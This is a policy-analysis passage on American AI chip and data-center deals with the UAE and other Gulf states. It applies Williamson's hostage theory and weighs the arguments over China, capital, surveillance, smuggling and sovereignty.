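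Suppose a developer prepares a site for one tenant. The preparation costs $1.2 billion for each year of use and is worth nothing to anyone else. Running the site costs another $2 billion in any year the tenant uses it. The tenant does not know in advance how much a year's use will be worth, and any value from zero to $10 billion is equally likely.

If the tenant can leave without paying, the developer has to charge $4 billion for a year's use to break even. The tenant then takes the site six times in ten, and the developer earns $2 billion above its running costs each time. That averages $1.2 billion, which is what the developer spent. The site is empty whenever a year's use is worth between $2 billion and $4 billion, even though using it would more than cover the running costs.

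Now suppose the tenant must pay $1.2 billion if it walks away. The developer can cut the rent to $3.2 billion and still break even. The tenant then uses the site eight times in ten, and its average gain rises from $1.8 billion to $2 billion. The tenant benefits from offering this payment as a hostage because doing so lowers its rent.

Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site works this way, although it comes from the chip supplier, not the tenant. No such guarantee has been announced in Abu Dhabi, so G42 must bear the risk of an empty building or charge more to cover it. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimates, about $2.8 billion of long-lived construction would be at risk if the first 200 megawatts got neither chips nor a tenant.

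#### The American investments as a hostage

Williamson also considered deals in which each side invests in assets that depend on the other. Both lose if the relationship ends, though neither hands anything over. The UAE's matched investment looks like such a deal, with American machines in Abu Dhabi and Emirati money in the United States. How well it works depends on who owns the chips in Stargate UAE, which the partners have not disclosed, and on how Washington measures whether the investments match.

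If an American company owns the chips at a 1-gigawatt site, the UAE could seize up to $30 billion of hardware on opening day. Under the dollar-for-dollar version of the match, the UAE would have $44 billion in American projects, where US courts and the Treasury could reach it, and that would be a strong deterrent. Under the White House's looser wording, a one-tenth stake worth $4.4 billion, about a seventh of the hardware's value, might satisfy the match.

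If G42 owns the chips, the building contains little American property to seize. Nearly all the exposure is then Emirati, because G42 would have paid for the site and its hardware and would still need American permission to renew the hardware. G42 is also increasing its exposure in the United States. EnterpriseAM reports that G42's subsidiary Core42 secured $550 million from HSBC in June 2026, is expanding its New York site from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis.

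Outright seizure is unlikely in either case, since the UAE wants many more American companies to come. Pressure over rent, electricity prices or what a chatbot may say is more plausible. Williamson's theory also applies to such pressure, because his main worry was that whoever holds a hostage may invent a reason to keep it. He wrote that a king with two daughters he loves equally should offer the ugly one as a hostage, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her.

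Emirati shares in American companies are a fairly safe hostage by this standard. Freezing them would hurt Abu Dhabi, give Washington little and scare other foreign investors. Chip licenses are riskier because Washington loses almost nothing by delaying one and can do so repeatedly. The reported delay of licenses in 2025, until the UAE settled its investments, is the behavior Williamson warned about, though the Commerce Department could reasonably answer that it was enforcing a promise.

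### What the companies gain

American companies have the least to lose, because most of them have committed little in the Gulf that they cannot move or resell. The main exceptions are the cloud companies that built sites with their own money. Ownership exposes them to risks that a tenant can avoid, such as the bombing of Amazon's data centers in Bahrain and the UAE.

The companies also become harder to replace as customers build on their products. Eden and colleagues describe research on Mexico's bargaining with foreign carmakers, which found that the government was strongest when the carmakers wanted to enter. The carmakers gained power once they had tied themselves to local suppliers and dealers. OpenAI may similarly gain power over an oil company that builds its field planning around OpenAI's agents. In Goldman's article on OpenAI for Countries, Pierre-Carl Langlais, co-founder of the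 French AI developer Pleias, compared the strategy with that of the big cloud providers, which offered customers large credits until they were "locked".

A government can limit this by keeping its data in portable formats and running a second model, as the UAE can with Jais. That costs money and gives worse results on difficult tasks, but it makes a threat to leave more believable.

Eden and colleagues list several ways to keep a bargain from deteriorating, including local partners, sites in several countries, a steady supply of new technology and a role for the host government in the venture. OpenAI has all four, with G42 as a partner and MGX as a shareholder. If the Emirati government imposed worse terms on OpenAI, it would reduce the value of its own shares in the company.

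### The case for the deals

#### Keeping Chinese suppliers out

Supporters of the deals say that if Washington refused to sell, the Gulf would buy from China. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (2026) that the Gulf states could pursue their plans with Beijing, though by a longer and more complicated route. In *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies as war with Iran approached, Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin also treat China as a viable alternative. They write that China's chips are less advanced, but that China does not tightly restrict their export and leads in open-source models.

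A Gulf state's threat to turn to China is more believable for some uses than others. No rival matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, according to EnterpriseAM, and American alternatives from AMD and Qualcomm need the same permits. A Gulf state would therefore lose a great deal by turning to China if it wanted to train a frontier model, but much less if it wanted to run open models for its ministries. Huawei would also have to supply customers abroad when Chinese companies already want more advanced chips than they can get.

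American deals have not shut China out of the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both keep commercial ties with China, although War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) describes the deals as binding partners to one camp's technology and locking out the other. American chips also run Chinese open models well, so selling hardware does not determine whose models people use. The deals have mostly secured G42's break with Huawei and the choice of American equipment for the largest sites. These gains have some value, but they fall short of keeping the Gulf out of China's reach.

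#### Capital and electricity

Soliman calls the Gulf "an external accelerator" for American AI because it can supply money and build quickly. The CSIS paper emphasizes electricity. Data centers used 4.4 percent of American power in 2023, and the paper says that share could triple by 2028, while permits and crowded grids delay new projects. By this argument, a data center in Abu Dhabi adds capacity that the United States could not otherwise have had in time.

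The argument holds only if American sites are stalled and Gulf power stays cheap. OpenAI's 10-gigawatt lease in Ohio and the speed of SpaceX's construction in Memphis suggest that the largest companies are not stalled, though smaller developers may have a harder time.

The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) questions whether Saudi Arabia can keep its price advantage over American data center sites. The kingdom sells electricity for less than it costs to generate. The state can absorb the loss while data centers use 1 percent of the country's power. AGSI warns that the subsidy may become a burden on the budget if that share reaches 11 percent, and that the price advantage will shrink if the government passes more of the cost to operators. AGSI also notes that the leading American labs have already committed most of their training through 2027 to other suppliers.

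Water is a weaker objection to the deals than it first appears, because desalination uses little energy compared with the chips. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 1,024 chips in the UAE would use 34.3 million liters of water a year for evaporative cooling and emit 9,624 tons of carbon dioxide. It describes a loop in which cooling needs desalinated water, desalination needs energy, and generating that energy causes more emissions. Modern desalination takes about 4 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 liters, so the cluster's water would need about 140 megawatt-hours a year. The cluster's emissions imply that it would use some 20,600 megawatt-hours of electricity, so desalination would add less than 1 percent. Older plants that boil seawater use several times as much energy as modern ones, but the chips would still cause nearly all the emissions.

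There is a stronger case for taking Gulf capital than for using Gulf electricity, at least for companies such as Luma that cannot easily raise money elsewhere. The benefit to the United States as a whole depends on how much of the Emirati money would have gone into American data centers anyway.

#### Spreading American AI

A third argument is that the deals could extend American influence. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in 2025 that American technology could be one of the "powerful instruments of diplomacy abroad", Goldman reported. Soliman expects Gulf data centers running on American chips and software to set standards across the Middle East, South Asia and parts of Africa. CSIS points to a $1 billion Emirati commitment to AI infrastructure and services in Africa and a similar deal that G42 leads in Vietnam. It suggests that such projects could partly replace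 the influence the United States is losing as it cuts foreign aid.

The influence may not all be American, however. An African ministry that buys its AI from G42 will deal with an Emirati company under an Emirati contract. The CSIS paper itself raises this problem with the example of TAMM, an Abu Dhabi platform for government services that G42, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in 2024. American companies supply the technology, but Abu Dhabi decides what officials do with it. The United States would gain sales and the ability to cut off supply, a blunt form of power, but it would have less say over the everyday rules that Soliman hopes to shape.

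### The case against the deals

#### Computing power outside the United States

Critics say that if AI becomes as important as oil, the United States should not depend on a supply it has to defend abroad. The CSIS authors list ways an enemy could interrupt that supply. In 2024, damage to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. In 2019, drones hit two Saudi oil facilities and stopped nearly half the kingdom's production. The CSIS authors conclude that compute will tie Washington to the Gulf more tightly than it admits in its official strategy. The war that followed has shown that the danger is real, but not yet that Washington depends on the Gulf for compute.

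The United States does not depend on Gulf computing now. The Middle East has roughly 1 gigawatt of data centers, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 planned, according to figures from the property firm JLL cited by EnterpriseAM. Those totals include ordinary data centers, and the planned part may never be built. The danger would arise if American companies came to rely on the planned 12 gigawatts for services at home. Export rules could limit that reliance by requiring a company to keep most of its capacity in the United States, as the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have done.

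Soliman told EnterpriseAM that Ukraine had shown how to build computing capacity "brilliantly" under fire. Ukraine is an awkward example for his purpose because in 2022 it protected much of its government data by moving it to cloud servers in other countries, as Amazon told its Gulf customers to do.

#### Chips that reach China

Opponents also fear that American chips will end up in Chinese hands through smuggling or rental. CSIS considers the worry justified, though it notes the security conditions attached to the 2025 approvals.

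The hostage theory gives a reason to expect G42 to follow the rules. If it sold 1,000 chips to a smuggler for $40,000 more than each had cost, it would make $40 million but risk losing access to tens of billions of dollars of equipment. An employee who takes a bribe or a customer who hides its Chinese owner does not face the same choice, so inspections and customer checks are needed to stop them.

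In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip, which is older than Blackwell. Smuggled H200s matter little if China can buy them, so the case for strict controls now rests on Blackwell, Vera Rubin and later chips, and on remote use of them.

#### Help for surveillance

The Gulf monarchies punish political dissent, and American AI could help them identify dissenters. Abu Dhabi's Falcon Eye and Dubai's Oyoon already connect thousands of cameras to software that recognizes faces and interprets behavior, according to CSIS. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told Goldman that partnerships with governments raise "serious questions about how to protect human rights against government demands".

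Supporters can correctly answer that the cameras worked before the campus existed, which also shows why limiting the number of chips would do little to prevent abuse. Suppose each of the UAE's 11 million residents wrote 5,000 words a day in messages. At 2 tokens per Arabic word, that makes 110 billion tokens a day. If one chip can read 10,000 tokens a second, about 130 chips could read everything, and they would fill less than two racks. A modern language model could also judge what the messages mean, which older keyword-search software could not.

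Rules on how the chips are used would matter much more than rules on how many are exported. Washington dropped its own rules on use when it dropped the Diffusion Rule, and it would not enforce OpenAI's ban on mass surveillance. Supporters of the deals have their weakest reply to this objection.

American companies also decide which uses of AI are acceptable at home. Biddle, who accuses Anthropic of a double standard over its Abu Dhabi shareholder, points out that the US government uses AI for intelligence and immigration enforcement. His argument weakens the claim that selling to an ally guarantees acceptable uses, though it does not make Gulf surveillance less harmful.

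#### A precedent for other buyers

If the UAE can get chips by investing in the United States, other rich states will expect the same, and poorer allies will ask why they cannot. *Sovereign AI* (2025) provides a model that helps show which states can follow the UAE. In the model, a government should keep spending on its own AI as long as the last dollar brings a return above μ/α, where μ is how scarce public money is and α is how much the government values independence. A Gulf state with μ = 1 and α = 2 would need a return of just 50 cents on the dollar, while a country with μ = 1.5 and α = 1 would need $1.50. These numbers are illustrative, but the paper uses the same reasoning to contrast the Gulf with India, which has to ration computing power.

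An investment condition would therefore favor wealthy buyers over trustworthy ones. The alternative is to trade chips for security, as in the "conditional compute sharing" that the newsletter Transformer described earlier. Foreign data centers would get easier access to American chips in return for inspections, reports and security commitments. The policy researcher Tim Fist suggested this could grow into a "chips-for-peace" system, modeled on the American program that shared civilian nuclear technology in exchange for safeguards.

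The UAE has invested, but it has also accepted a US export officer and fought alongside the United States against Iran, and few countries could offer all three. If Saudi Arabia gets the same status mainly in return for investment, the critics' fear will look much more reasonable.

### Dependence as a stage toward autonomy

Gulf officials and their supporters do not deny that they depend on the United States. Soliman, who is also a director at the consultancy McLarty Associates, told EnterpriseAM that sovereignty is "a spectrum of growing autonomy". He argues that the Gulf states make themselves hard to abandon by joining America's computing network, and that open models, cheap energy and careful investment will then reduce what any one foreign power can deny them. He also sees "a genuine lock-in effect" that would survive a change of party control in Congress.

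The history of Aramco makes this sound plausible, since Saudi Arabia began as a dependent host and ended as an owner. But the CSIS paper points out an important difference between oil and compute. Whoever controls an oil field controls the oil, while computing power depends on chips, software, energy and buildings, which are controlled by different countries. The Gulf states can gain control of the energy and the buildings without coming any closer to making their own chips.

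Having a data center on its territory does not give a state full control over it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, argues that legal authority over a site does not necessarily bring control over its equipment or data, and that the operator's nationality can give another government influence over the site. This influence can extend to a company's nationality. G42 must become a US company to be sure of keeping its exemption past April 2027, so it would have to accept more American law to get more certain access to chips.

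Soliman's view holds up better for using AI than for making it, since the UAE can run open models on chips it already owns. A cutoff would hurt less each year as open models improve. But a government that wanted to stay at the frontier would still need new American chips every few years.

The Gulf states could bargain better together. Yasir Atalan of CSIS told EnterpriseAM that they should treat their investments as a shared project, but each is now building its own system, and Abu Dhabi and Riyadh compete for the same tenants. In a war, a state running its own machines also has fewer places to move its data and computing than Amazon does. Several Gulf governments are interested in keeping backup servers abroad under their own law, but none has such an arrangement yet, and it would make them dependent in a new way on the host country, which would have to store data it could not inspect.

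Phenomenal World (2026), a journal of political economy, is less confident than Soliman. It says the alliance could bring the Gulf either "economic dynamism" or "acute vulnerability", and that Iran's strikes leave the outcome uncertain.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Many of the disagreements in this debate are about things that could be measured. The table separates these from differences in judgment that would remain even if everyone had the same information.

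| Question | Evidence that would help settle it | Judgment that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Would the Gulf turn to China? | How many advanced chips Chinese companies can export, and at what price | How much risk is worth taking to keep a rival out |
| Does Emirati money add American capacity? | A public, audited list of projects and when investors planned them | Whether access to chips should be for sale |
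| Do chips or access reach China? | Inspection results and the identity of cloud customers | How small a leak is acceptable |
| Do the deals help repression? | Independent audits of how ministries use the systems | How much harm to Gulf residents should weigh against American gains |
| Are the Gulf states becoming more independent? | What still works after a year without new US chips or software | How much prosperity independence is worth |

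Most of the evidence in the middle column is not public, and the governments and companies that could publish it have reasons not to. Washington gains leverage by keeping its terms vague, and G42 would not want customers to see which of its services a US order could stop.

Better evidence would not end every dispute, because some are conflicts of interest. An American and an Emirati official could agree on how long Abu Dhabi's data centers would run without new American chips, but the American would want that time to be short enough to give Washington influence, and the Emirati would want it to be longer.
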